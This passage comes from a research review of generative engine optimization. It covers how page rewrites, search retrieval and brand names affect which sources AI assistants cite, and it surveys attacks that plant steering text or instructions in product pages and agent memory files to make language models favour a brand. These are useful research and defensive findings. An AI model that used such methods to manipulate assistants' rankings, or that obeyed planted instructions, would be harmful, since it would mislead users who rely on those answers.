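| Persuasive passage written in one attempt | Ability to publish | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| StealthRank | Model weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
| RAF | Model weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | Model weights | 0.013 | 0% | −0.002 |

The methods that needed the most access did worst, even on Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights they had used. This is probably because they developed their text under one prompt and it was then scored under another, as would happen on a real assistant. Repeated-query search tested its drafts on the same prompt used for scoring, and needed an average of only 74 model responses per target. Weights might be more useful to an attacker who also knew the prompt.

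It is more surprising that an ordinary rewrite did so well. After Nimase and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, its gain was not significantly smaller than that of repeated-query search. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because a rewrite could change the whole description while the other methods could only add text to the end. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanity's Last Choice* that in comparisons of this kind, a method can look better simply because it is allowed to edit more.

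Nimase and colleagues also scored the same set of existing StealthRank texts twice. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 with the shared one. The scripts differed in prompt format, product order and other respects, and the researchers didn't isolate the cause. Two of them, Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu, had also worked on StealthRank, so they were unlikely to be biased against it. A fivefold difference from scoring alone is a good reason to distrust any single success rate, including CORE's, which this comparison didn't cover.

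### Newer models

No published study seems to have retested these attacks, on web pages or product descriptions, with a model released in 2026. The newest model in the ranking tests is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. When Xing and colleagues tried text developed on Llama-3.1-8B against it, RAF's targets had an average rank of 5.76 and StealthRank's 5.95. Both figures are slightly worse than the 5.5 expected by chance, although the researchers describe the result as partial effectiveness. The test provides no evidence that gibberish or near-gibberish developed on a small open model can manipulate a large commercial one. It doesn't show how GPT-5.1 would respond to planted commands, or to persuasive text developed by querying GPT-5.1 itself.

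*Bad Memory* (2026) offers indirect evidence on newer models. The study planted instructions in the files where an AI agent keeps notes between sessions. The instructions had one of three goals, including making the agent favour a brand. Across all three goals, the attacks succeeded in 18% of trials with Claude Opus 4.7, 23% with GPT-5.2 and 42% with GPT-5.5. In one example, Opus 4.7 recognised the brand instruction and refused to follow it, but left it in the file, where it remained for later sessions. An agent has more reason to trust its own notes than a stranger's web page, so these rates don't apply to search, but they do suggest that newer models are still vulnerable to planted instructions.

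### Pages that search must find first

Nearly all these experiments gave the model the altered text directly or told it where to look. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks, including CORE, RAF and StealthRank, with the missing search and selection steps restored. In the test system, a search program picked ten products from an Amazon catalogue. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then reordered the ten, kept the top five and recommended three. The researchers added steering text to products the model had originally placed sixth or tenth, re-indexed the catalogue and ran the search again.

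About a fifth of the products from tenth place dropped out of the search results. Products carrying standard commands to the model dropped out most often, with only 59% still appearing, because the added words weakened the match between the product and the query. Between 87% and 98.5% of the products with text from CORE or repeated-query search still appeared.

The reordering step tended to help the attackers because it also used a language model, and the steering text often led that model to move the product up. Over the whole process, the methods based on weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, even though the researchers had used Qwen3-8B's own weights. The success rate of the effective methods fell by an average of 13.8%, but they remained a real threat.

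These figures probably overstate what an unknown publisher could achieve, because every target had already reached the top ten before the attack. The experiment measured how often steering text made a page lose its place in the search results, but not how an obscure page could gain one. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found no technique with a stable effect across platforms on whether a page is found.

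The seed company's invented figures show how much this matters. A search returned its article 10% of the time, and its overall citation rate was 0.48%. Suppose a planted command raises the chance of citation after retrieval from 12% to 80%, but cuts the article's appearances in search results by two fifths. The citation rate becomes 0.4 × 0.06 × 0.8, or 1.9%, which is four times the original rate but far below 80%. If a search had originally returned the article 80% of the time, the same command would bring the rate to about 15%. Steering text is therefore most useful to publishers whose pages already rank well, or who can post on a website that does.

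## Test environments that include search and competing publishers

Rewriting a page affects both whether a search returns it and how the model uses it. When Yin and colleagues restored the search step in tests of text written to steer the model, some of the promoted products dropped out of the results. An honest rewrite can also make a page drop out.

Suppose the seed company rewrites its lawn article, and the model becomes 20% more likely to cite it when a search returns it. But the new wording matches people's queries less well, so searches return it 25% less often. The company keeps

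1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90

of its original citations, and its citation rate falls from 0.48% to 0.43%. A fixed-source experiment would have reported a gain of 20%. To make up for the lost searches, the rewrite would have to raise citation after retrieval by a third.

### Ordinary rewrites with search restored

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built their own search system to see how often this happens. They took 300 queries from each of nine existing datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and shopping, and collected up to 100 Google results for each of the 2,700 queries. This gave them 171,003 web pages. They also kept the structural fields that earlier benchmarks had discarded: each page's title, headings, short description written for search engines, and machine-readable labels known as schema markup.

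The system answers a query in three steps:

1. A standard formula called BM25 picks 100 passages. It rewards passages that contain the query's words and penalises long ones.
2. A language model rescores the 100 passages for relevance and keeps the best ten. This is called reranking.
3. GPT-5-mini writes an answer from those ten and cites its sources.

For each query, the researchers chose one of the final ten pages at random. GPT-5-mini rewrote it without seeing the query, and the researchers put the new version into the index and ran the search again. They tested eight of the recipes from Aggarwal and colleagues, a combination of all eight, and AutoGEO, the learned rewriter that had beaten every fixed recipe on Gemini.

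| What the rewrite changed | In top 20 after retrieval | In top 10 after reranking | Cited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Body text: fluency | −1% | −9% | −1% |
| Body text: statistics | −2% | −10% | −4% |
| Body text: quotations | −1% | −10% | −7% |
| Body text: technical terms | −14% | −20% | −6% |
| Body text: AutoGEO | −36% | −42% | −22% |
| Body text: average of all ten methods | −9% | −16% | −6% |
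| Structural fields only: average of all ten | +22% | −17% | +2% |

None of the ten ways of rewriting the body text increased citations. Retrieval worsened most when a rewrite replaced common words with rarer ones. In an example from Kim and colleagues, "eating" became "alimentary routines", a phrase few people would search for. AutoGEO did worst, apparently because it made pages much longer and so diluted the words that matched the query.

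The 16% figure probably overstates the harm to an average page, because every page in the test started in the top ten and so could drop out of it but not move into it. Almost any edit would push a few pages out, and 5.8% of them slipped only from tenth place to eleventh. A page that started in eleventh place might have moved up, but the experiment didn't include any.

Citations fell by 6%, while presence in the top ten fell by 16%. The pages still in the context therefore had a citation rate 12% above the original average (0.94 ÷ 0.84 = 1.12). Either the rewrites helped once the model had the page, or the pages that dropped out were ones it would seldom have cited anyway. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

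The loss at the retrieval step also depends on the kind of search. With dense retrieval, which compares the meaning of texts instead of their words, the average loss shrank from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's from 36% to 2%. With a mixture of the two kinds of search, the loss was 5%. Chen and Koudas report that the rankings behind commercial assistants match queries by meaning, so the smaller loss may be more realistic. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, citations fell by 12%, twice as much as with GPT-5-mini.

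Rewriting only the structural fields made pages much easier to find but barely raised citations, and the model took most of its quotations from the body text. Kim and colleagues then designed a method for the whole process, from search to citation. It puts important names and numbers in the structural fields, moves the main claim to the start of the body, and leaves anything already clear unchanged. This raised the share of queries for which the answer cited the page from 50% to 58%, a substantial gain. However, the researchers designed the method after seeing what had failed in the same environment, so it still needs to be tested elsewhere.

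A page can also be too well adapted to search. When three language models rewrote the same pages, Llama 3.3 produced short texts full of keywords. Its versions ranked highest at retrieval in 42% of comparisons, more often than those of either other model, but came first in the final answer in only 7%.

### Why a page goes uncited

Most GEO methods give every page the same treatment. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) began by asking what was wrong with each page. They had a language model explain the difference between the cited and uncited page in 949 pairs, each drawn from the results for a single query. Three annotators relabelled 100 pairs and agreed with the model on 84% of them.

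In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page didn't contain what the user needed. For example, a page on British tax dates can't answer a question about American ones. Another 23.6% had technical faults, such as text that loads only when a browser runs a script. Poor presentation explained 5.4%, and the researchers found no fault with the page in the remaining 5.5%. These shares depend on the order of the checks, because a page with both a technical fault and poor presentation counts only as a technical failure. Even so, they suggest that polishing the style achieves so little because most uncited pages lack the answer.

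Tian and colleagues built AgentGEO, which acts on the diagnosis. It compares an uncited page with a cited rival, picks a repair for the likely fault, applies it to a copy and asks the question again. If the model still doesn't cite the page, AgentGEO tries another repair. It then merges the repairs that worked for different queries and applies them only to the passages that need them. For each of 204 pages, the researchers gave it 20 sample queries and tested the result on 40 others.

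In the main test, which gave the page directly to the model, AgentGEO raised the citation rate from 56.6% to 79.5% while changing about 5% of the text. AutoGEO reached 68.8%, and simplifying the language, one of the original recipes, reached 71.1%.

Another test made each page compete for a place in the context. With 50 rival pages and room for ten, BM25 returned the original pages 51.7% of the time and the repaired ones 67.4%. The citation rate among the returned pages rose only from 85.2% to 89.4%. The overall citation rate rose from 43.6% to 59.8%, and most of that gain came from retrieval.

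This result seems to contradict what Kim and colleagues found, but the conditions were different. AgentGEO had sample queries to work from, so it could add the words that searchers use, whereas the rewriters in SAGEO Arena had none. Some of AgentGEO's pages also started outside the top ten, so they had room to rise. However, the test included only fifty rivals, and the improvement in retrieval might be much smaller against millions of pages.

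Tian and colleagues also tried ChatGPT's search mode. They put the pages online and told it to fetch them, so its search didn't have to find them. It cited 39% of the original pages and 48% of the repaired ones. With only 160 queries, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

For some pages, no repair worked. The researchers tested a university's page about its machine learning course on a query for the best online courses. AgentGEO filled in the missing details, but the model still cited the course platform Coursera, presumably because of its reputation. A preference for established sites may discourage honest publishers, but it partly helps an assistant's operator because it also limits what an unknown manipulator can do by editing a page.

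### A common standard

Kim and Tian's results show how much depends on the experimenter's choices about which pages are eligible, what information the rewriter has about the queries and how much it may change. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen and colleagues propose a common way to describe these choices. They classify each edit by the part of the page it changes, the operation it performs and the cue it is meant to affect. For instance, moving a key fact to the top of an article changes the document's structure (the part) by reordering (the operation) to make the fact more prominent (the cue).

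Under the proposal, a study would report three measurements:

- the page's visibility before and after the edit;
- how well the system does the user's task before and after, judged by evidence that doesn't come from the edited page;
- the share of edits that obeyed the rules, such as a rule against deleting caveats.

Few experiments so far have included the second measurement, but it matters most to users. A user loses nothing if an edited page is cited more often because it contains a better answer.

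The researchers suggest comparing assistants by giving each one the same edited pages, or by letting the same optimiser develop new edits against each. The choice can change which assistant appears more vulnerable, because edits developed on one model may fail on another. A fair test of vulnerability therefore needs new edits for each assistant, although this takes more work. The proposal contains no experiments, and nobody has yet shown that adopting it makes results more consistent.

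### When competitors rewrite too

Only a few pages can enter the context, so one publisher's gain is usually another's loss. Puerto and colleagues, whose single-publisher tests found few rewrites that worked, also tested what happens when several publishers use the same rewrite. They applied their two most successful methods, a summary for language models and a combination of the other rewrites, to between one and ten of the products competing for a recommendation from GPT-4o-mini. Each product gained less as more products received the same rewrite, and the gain approached zero when all of them did.

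A list of ten has the same ten places however the sellers write their descriptions, so if all ten sellers appear in it, their average gain must be zero. Each seller still has an incentive to rewrite. Suppose a lone adopter gains 0.36 places, as the summary achieved for retail products, and takes them equally from its nine rivals, at 0.04 each. If all nine rivals adopt the method and one seller doesn't, that seller loses 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, and can recover them by adopting it too. In this simple model, rewriting always leaves a seller 0.36 places higher than doing nothing would. Once all ten have rewritten, they are back where they started, apart from what they spent on rewriting.

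*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an AI-written answer a page loses if it stays unedited while its competitors are rewritten. All six researchers work at Capital One, an American bank. They used the test queries of Aggarwal and colleagues, with five pages per query, and rewrote between zero and four of the target page's competitors in a mixture of styles. With gpt-oss-120b writing the answers, an unedited page received 20.0% of the answer when its competitors were also unedited, and 18.0% on average across all five levels of competition. Adding quotations to the page raised its share to 22.0% against unedited competitors, but its average across the five levels was only 19.6%, slightly less than the 20.0% it received when no page was rewritten.

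Their own method chooses its edits after reading the competing pages. A search program tried combinations of 15 kinds of edit on thousands of queries, and the researchers used the results to train a small model to pick a combination for a new page. The method averaged 29.9% under competition, compared with 25.2% for the best existing system. Its score fell by 11.4% as the number of rewritten competing pages rose from none to four.

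Sourirajan and colleagues say their method's score declines more slowly under competition than any other method's, but this is hard to reconcile with their averages. Their method scored 8.2% lower in the test with competition than in the test with unedited rivals, while an authoritative tone scored 4.1% lower. The method's large lead is more convincing than the claim that it is resilient.

The rewriting also lowered a language model's rating of how faithful the text was to the original page, from 8.29 to 4.90. This doesn't prove fabrication, because the rewriting instructions forbade invented facts and the rating can't distinguish true additions from false ones, but it still gives honest publishers reason for caution. So does the test's lack of a search step, since Kim and colleagues found that additions which broaden a page beyond the query hurt it at reranking.

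### A repeated game between attackers

Nestaas and colleagues found that sellers who attack an assistant can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. But sellers compete in the same market repeatedly, and one who expects retaliation may choose not to attack. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) works out when sellers would make that choice.

In the model, two sellers divide a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse, some customers leave, and the two share a market worth only *β*, which is less than 1. If neither succeeds, they split the market evenly. One seller's average payoff is then as follows, with an example for *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.2:

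| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | 1/2 = 0.50 | (1 − p)/2 = 0.25 |
| Seller attacks | 1/2 + p/2 − c = 0.70 | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c = 0.35 |

Whatever the rival does, attacking pays better in a single period, yet two attackers get 0.35 each when they could have had 0.50.

Now suppose the game never ends, and each seller holds back until the other attacks, then attacks for ever. A seller who breaks the peace gains 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 once and loses 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 in every later period. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *δ*, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Peace holds if the later losses are at least as large as the gain:

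0.15 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.20, so δ ≥ 0.57.

The general condition is

δ ≥ (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β)p²).

Restraint is easier to sustain when attacks are more expensive or mutual attacks do more damage. Lowering the success rate *p* can make restraint harder or easier, depending on how far it falls. If attacks in the example succeeded 90% of the time, the threshold for *δ* would be 0.52. A defence that cut the success rate to 50% would raise the threshold to 0.57, because mutual attacks would do less damage and so be less of a deterrent. Two sellers with a *δ* of 0.55 would therefore refrain from attacking before the defence but attack after it. A defence that cut the success rate to 20% would lower the threshold to 0.43, and at 10% an attack on a peaceful rival would only break even.

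This result relies on demanding assumptions. The basic model has only two sellers, their products are interchangeable, and each learns after every period whether the other attacked. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and that this makes restraint harder. Milder retaliation also makes restraint harder. If a seller answers an attack with a single attack of its own, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 2*c*/*p*, or 0.80 in the example.

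The low cost of attacks may be the biggest obstacle to voluntary restraint. Hu takes figures of $15 to $450 from experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues. If an attack costs $50 and the market yields $100,000 per period, *c* is 0.0005 and the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.71. If sellers are also anonymous and can leave after one good month, restraint looks unlikely. Hu's warning about half-effective defences is also weaker than it seems, because it applies only where sellers were already restraining themselves.

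### From a simulated search system to a commercial one

In a simulation, researchers can change one page, run the same query again and find the step at which the page's chance of being cited rose or fell. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do this with a working assistant. Including search is clearly right, because when Chen and Koudas looked at why ChatGPT cited some pages of a website more than others, retrieval explained 32% of the variation and the properties of the page only 2.8%.

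However, the simulated search differs from the real one in ways that affect the results. Kim and colleagues filled their index with pages from Google, but Chen and Koudas found that the assistants' own searches almost never return the pages that Google or Bing do, even for Gemini. A page in SAGEO Arena therefore competes against different pages than it would in ChatGPT. These simulations also score a page only on its content, without considering links from other sites or a record of spam.

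SAGEO Arena's main test also searches only once, using the user's exact words, whereas ChatGPT often writes its own queries. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), an observational study of the working product, found that ChatGPT's candidate pages vary considerably when the same question is repeated, and that pages appearing in more of the repeated runs were more likely to be cited. When Kim and colleagues reworded their queries in four ways, the optimised pages lost visibility every time, most when the query became more general. A gain measured on one wording may therefore shrink in practice.

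Another limitation of the competition simulations is that the researchers choose how many publishers rewrite their pages and how they do it. Nobody has measured either for the web as a whole, so the simulations can show what would happen at a given level of adoption, but not how close the web is to that level.

Simulations are therefore better at finding mechanisms than at predicting citation rates. They reasonably support the conclusion that unusual vocabulary can make a page lose its place in a word-based search, or that a page without the answer needs more than better prose. A claim that a rewrite will reduce a publisher's citations in ChatGPT by 6% would go too far. Even a simulation that matched ChatGPT today would need checking again after ChatGPT's model or search system changed.

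## What records of working assistants show about which pages are cited

Researchers can put thousands of questions to real assistants, rather than simulated ones, and save the answers with their links. These records show which pages the assistants cite, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because the researchers haven't changed anything to test its effect.

### Ninety days of answers

The most detailed record so far comes from Chen and Koudas, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. 651 questions were about home internet service in the US, where a few large brands dominate, and 55 were about software that helps architecture and construction firms write proposals, a market of small and little-known vendors. The assistants gave 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

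The researchers used the interfaces that the companies offer to developers, and small models. For home internet, the three assistants behaved very differently:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Sonar |
| Answers | 58,590 | 26,069 | 58,590 |
| Pages cited per answer | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Answers that cite nothing | 30.8% | 15.6% | 95.8% |
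| Citations that go to internet providers' own websites | 64.3% | 16.8% | 6.8% |

The results in the Perplexity column deserve little weight. They look odd because Strauss and colleagues counted three or four citations per question from Perplexity's models in 2025. The difference may come from how the interface delivers links.

### Why an FAQ block seems to work

GEO guides often tell publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to their pages. In the home internet record, pages with such a block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. This is not good evidence for the advice, because the same difference could appear even if the blocks had no effect.

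Suppose a large internet provider and a small one each have 100 pages. An assistant cites every page of the large provider 20 times and every page of the small one 10 times, whether or not the page has an FAQ block. The large provider has put a block on 43 of its pages, and the small provider on 23. The averages are then

with a block: (43 × 20 + 23 × 10) ÷ 66 = 16.5 citations

without a block: (57 × 20 + 77 × 10) ÷ 134 = 14.3 citations

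A useless FAQ block appears to increase citations by about 16%, but only because the provider that gets more citations also uses more blocks. The citation counts are invented, but 43% and 23% are the real shares of pages with an FAQ block on the most-cited and least-cited quarters of websites in the record.

Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with other pages of the same website. Their model is

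log₂(1 + citations) = the website's own level + the effects of the page's features + a remainder

The first term absorbs anything that all the pages of a website share, such as a famous name. In the example, it would absorb the whole difference between the two providers and leave the block with an effect of zero. The same thing happened to every common recommendation that the researchers tested:

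| Feature of the page | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---:|---:|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading, by one standard deviation | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All five differences across websites were statistically significant, and none of the differences within a website was.

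Moore and Dunne (2026) faced the same problem in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, which covers about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Both work for Discovered Labs, a GEO firm. Their questions concerned the markets of 19 business software companies. Across websites, faster pages had fewer citations because the big brands in this sample had slow pages, whereas Chen and Koudas found that faster pages had more. Neither study found an effect of speed among pages of the same website. FAQ blocks also made no significant difference within the software companies' own websites.

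A lot of published advice is based on comparisons across websites. Kumar and Palkhouski (2025), in *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior*, scored 1,100 pages and reported a correlation of 0.63 between citation and structured data, which includes schema markup. They advised publishers to add structured data but acknowledged that a brand's reputation could affect both the scores and the citations.

Comparing pages within one website would miss any benefit that good markup gives the whole website, because every page would share it. Large companies also build their pages from shared templates, which leaves few differences to compare. The result is therefore good evidence that the figures from comparing different websites are inflated, but weaker evidence that FAQ blocks and markup are useless.

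### What the cited pages have in common

One kind of feature was still associated with more citations in this comparison, namely how closely a page matched the meaning of the questions. Chen and Koudas measured this for each page's title and paragraphs. Within a website, a page whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations, and a page whose title matched better had 14.1% more. Both features passed all five of the study's statistical checks, which included removing the effects of the other features and repeating the analysis on different parts of the record. Moore and Dunne measured shared words and found a similar result, with roughly 30% more citations per standard deviation.

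This fits the fixed-source experiments, in which both Vishwakarma and colleagues and Wan and colleagues found that relevance to the question was among the strongest influences. Relevance seems to be mainly a matter of which questions a page can answer. When Chen and Koudas compared questions that led to a citation of a given page with questions that didn't, the ones that led to a citation matched the page better 88% of the time. A good match was much less useful for predicting how often an assistant would cite the page.

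The fourteen measured features explain very little of the variation in citation counts. About 13% of the variation lay between websites and 87% between pages of the same website, and the features accounted for only 3.4% of the variation within websites. Counts from odd-numbered days closely matched counts from even-numbered days, which implies that only about a tenth of the variation was day-to-day noise. Roughly three quarters of the variation was repeatable, lay within websites and was not explained by the features.

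Moore and Dunne give the website a larger role. A page's website alone explained 32% of the variation in their data. They conclude that most of the variation lies between websites, but 32% is too low to support that. Even with every feature included, their model explained at most 45%.

### Replaying the questions

A saved answer shows which pages an assistant linked to, but not which ones it found and left out. To identify those, Chen and Koudas sent the 651 questions through the interfaces again, 13 times on 11 days up to 7 October. For ChatGPT, this showed the model's queries and the order of the search results.

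ChatGPT's search returned 26 pages per question on average, and the answer cited three. Every cited page came from those results. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. The recommended features didn't help at this step either. Among pages with the same rank, those with FAQ blocks, author boxes or schema markup had slightly lower odds of being cited.

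The researchers then tested how well the replay explained the 90-day record. How often the replayed searches returned a page, and how often they placed it in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website. The page features explained 2.8%. When the researchers shuffled the replay results among the pages of each website, the 32% fell to 0.05%, so the figure was not an artifact of the method.

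The contrast somewhat understates the role of page content. Retrieval comes immediately before citation, so it was bound to predict citation better than anything earlier in the process, and the text of a page also helps determine whether it is retrieved. The 2.8% shows that fourteen fairly crude measures of a page don't capture whatever the search is responding to. Chen and Koudas could explain little of the search's ranking. Similarity in meaning between page and query correlated with rank at only 0.20, and shared words at 0.08.

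Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% didn't appear in Google's top 50 for any of the queries ChatGPT had written, and 99% didn't appear in Bing's top 30. However, about half the pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50. A publisher with a strong website may therefore do well in both Google and ChatGPT, but with different pages. This low overlap may not extend to Google's AI Overviews. Martinez cites an audit in which nearly half of the domains in AI Overviews also appeared in Google's ordinary top ten.

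The cited pages also change from one answer to the next, partly because ChatGPT writes new queries every time. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. The citations also drift over longer periods. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week windows. Within one window, about two thirds of the variation among a website's pages was repeatable. Windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation for ChatGPT and 47% for Gemini, while windows ten weeks apart shared only 14% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini. The replay, run after the main collection, likewise explained 42% of the variation in the last days of the record but only 14% in the first two weeks. Advice based on the pages that ChatGPT cited in July could be largely out of date by October.

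### The order of the sources and the names of the brands

Pages at the top of the list are cited often, perhaps because the search puts the best pages first or because the model favours whatever it reads first. To distinguish between these explanations, Chen and Koudas took eight real sources for each of 100 questions, turned off the search and showed the sources to the models in eight different orders, so that every source appeared once in every position.

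ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last (a difference of 17.6 percentage points before rounding). Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers wherever it appeared. Vishwakarma and colleagues found a large advantage for the first source in all six of their models, but they recorded which of two sources an answer cited *first*. A model that goes through its sources in order would show that advantage even if it cited both.

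Another experiment tested the effect of brand names. The researchers wrote factual profiles of internet providers and software vendors and asked each model to pick the best three of five, with the names hidden or shown. For ChatGPT, showing the names changed how often a product reached the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the question did. For Gemini, the change was 3.3 times as much. Showing the names of the publishers that had reviewed the products had a much smaller effect.

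A familiar name didn't always help. Spectrum, a large cable company, reached ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was shown, while Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. Even when the researchers told the model that they had assigned the names at random and that the names carried no information, the same profile reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

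An assistant is also more likely to cite websites that its model recommends without search. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT, without search, which websites it would recommend for each question. Those websites later supplied 47% of its citations, compared with 25% for websites it had recommended for a different question. Among retrieved pages with the same rank, those from websites the model had recommended had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. This doesn't show that the model's prior knowledge causes the citations, since the websites it recommends may also be better sources.

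### What happens on ChatGPT's own website

All of these results come from small models that the researchers accessed through developer interfaces. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, a different group studied ChatGPT's consumer website. They saved the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser while it answers, which usually includes its queries, the pages it found and the references it chose. They took 80 questions from a public collection of real conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked each one 20 times on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. They ran fewer questions on two other versions, which OpenAI withdrew before they finished.

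| Version of ChatGPT | Queries per answer | Main pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

Search behaviour changed considerably within a few months. GPT-5.2 searched in both Chinese and English for almost every Chinese question, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English about two thirds of the time. When a model searches only in English, a good Chinese page has little chance of being cited, even if the question was asked in Chinese. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in several rounds and limited more than half of its later queries to a particular website. This favours websites that were in the model's training data or its earlier search results.

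How often a page turned up in repeated searches was only modestly related to whether it was cited. Given one cited and one uncited page from a GPT-5.5 answer, picking the one that appeared more often in the other 19 runs would identify the cited page about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using position in the list instead would be about as accurate, at 62%. GPT-5.5 cited 19% of the pages ranked below fifteenth, whereas the small model that Chen and Koudas replayed cited 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Some of this gap is probably because the GPT-5.5 figure also counts supporting pages attached to a reference, which users may not see as separate links.

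The group also asked the same questions through OpenAI's developer interface, using the corresponding models, and collected five pages of Google results for each question. Together, the two sources contained only 28% of the pages that GPT-5.3 had cited on ChatGPT's website and 26% of those that GPT-5.5 had cited. They contained pages from about half of the cited websites. Some mismatch was inevitable, because two runs on ChatGPT's website shared only about 30% of their candidate pages. But 20 runs through the developer interface should have caught most of the pages that ChatGPT cites regularly.

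This limits how far the replay's results apply to the ChatGPT that most people use. Chen and Koudas collected both their answers and their replays through the interface, so their comparison of retrieval with page features is consistent, but their exact percentages may not hold for the consumer website. The browser data also can't confirm that ChatGPT cites only pages it has retrieved, because the group defined every reference as a retrieved page.

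### Do assistants prefer third-party media?

Marketers often hear that assistants favour independent reviews over a company's own pages. Much of the support for this claim comes from an earlier study, *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen et al., 2025). The researchers put consumer questions such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10" to Google and to a version of GPT-4o with web search. They then used a language model to sort the websites they returned into brands, social platforms and independent or "earned" media. The table gives the share of independent media.

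| | Google, Canada | GPT-4o, Canada | Google, US | GPT-4o, US |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cars | 40.6% | 69.1% | 45.1% | 81.9% |
| Consumer electronics | 54.1% | 77.6% | 51.7% | 92.1% |
| Software | 31.8% | 74.2% | 45.4% | 72.7% |

GPT-4o used far more independent media than Google in every case, and almost no social platforms. That may be because the questions asked for rankings, which review websites exist to provide. When Chen and Chen asked questions that showed a clear intention to buy, the share of brand websites rose, most of all for GPT. A year later, ChatGPT gave 64% of its citations about home internet to the providers' own websites, while Gemini gave 83% to third parties on the same kind of question. The types of source cited therefore depend on the question and the assistant, so an average across questions and assistants would not be very useful.

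Studies also define the categories differently. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, reports that about 78% of citations go to corporate websites, which seems to contradict Chen and Chen. But Kumar, who works for the GEO firm Ranqo, counts pages by other companies in the same field as corporate, so a software vendor's list of the best tools falls in this category even when it discusses a rival. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that third-party content dominated the citations of Chinese assistants, with news media supplying 28.8%.

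Chen and Chen advise companies to invest in coverage by independent media. Martinez points out that their study doesn't show that such coverage causes assistants to recommend a product. A good product may get both good reviews and the recommendation on its merits.

### From citations to visitors

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, studied visits from ChatGPT to Glasp, the website they work for. In January 2026 the company began revising its many pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. It rewrote titles as questions, put short answers at the top, merged duplicates and created pages that AI crawlers had tried to find.

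By May, monthly visits from ChatGPT to the whole website had grown 5.7-fold. Part of this growth came from more people using ChatGPT, since visits to pages the company had left alone also grew 3.5-fold. Visits to the changed pages grew 6.1-fold, so their growth relative to the unchanged pages was 6.1 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.75.

Even that figure could mislead, because the changed pages had been gaining on the others before January, by about 2.7% a week. Watanabe and Nakayashiki allowed for this with a model of the form

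log(visits to changed pages ÷ visits to other pages) = starting level + weekly trend + jump in January + change in trend after January

The estimated jump was a factor of 1.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 2.54. The researchers then ran a placebo test, estimating the jump as if the changes had happened on various earlier dates. The largest of these false jumps was a factor of about 1.9, bigger than the real one, whereas a reliable method would find little on the false dates. The test's p-value was 0.16. Watanabe and Nakayashiki rightly call their result suggestive.

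The monthly figures give another reason for doubt. The method assumes that ChatGPT's growth affects both groups equally, but between July and December 2025, before the company changed anything, visits to the untreated pages fell by two thirds while visits to the YouTube pages fell by one third. The company also added pages, so some of the gain may come from having more pages to find. Still, this analysis is more careful than most claims about GEO and traffic. Martinez found very few studies that measured visits.

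### Openings for manipulation

The records suggest that a manipulator's clearest opportunity may be a market whose vendors the model can rarely name from memory. The model behind ChatGPT could name the proposal software vendors from memory for only 2% to 16% of the questions, so ChatGPT had to get their names from its first search results. If an answer cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named the vendor were 39.7 times as high as otherwise. In home internet, where the model could already name the brands, they were only 4.2 times as high. A few planted articles about an unknown vendor could therefore affect answers much more than the same articles about Verizon.

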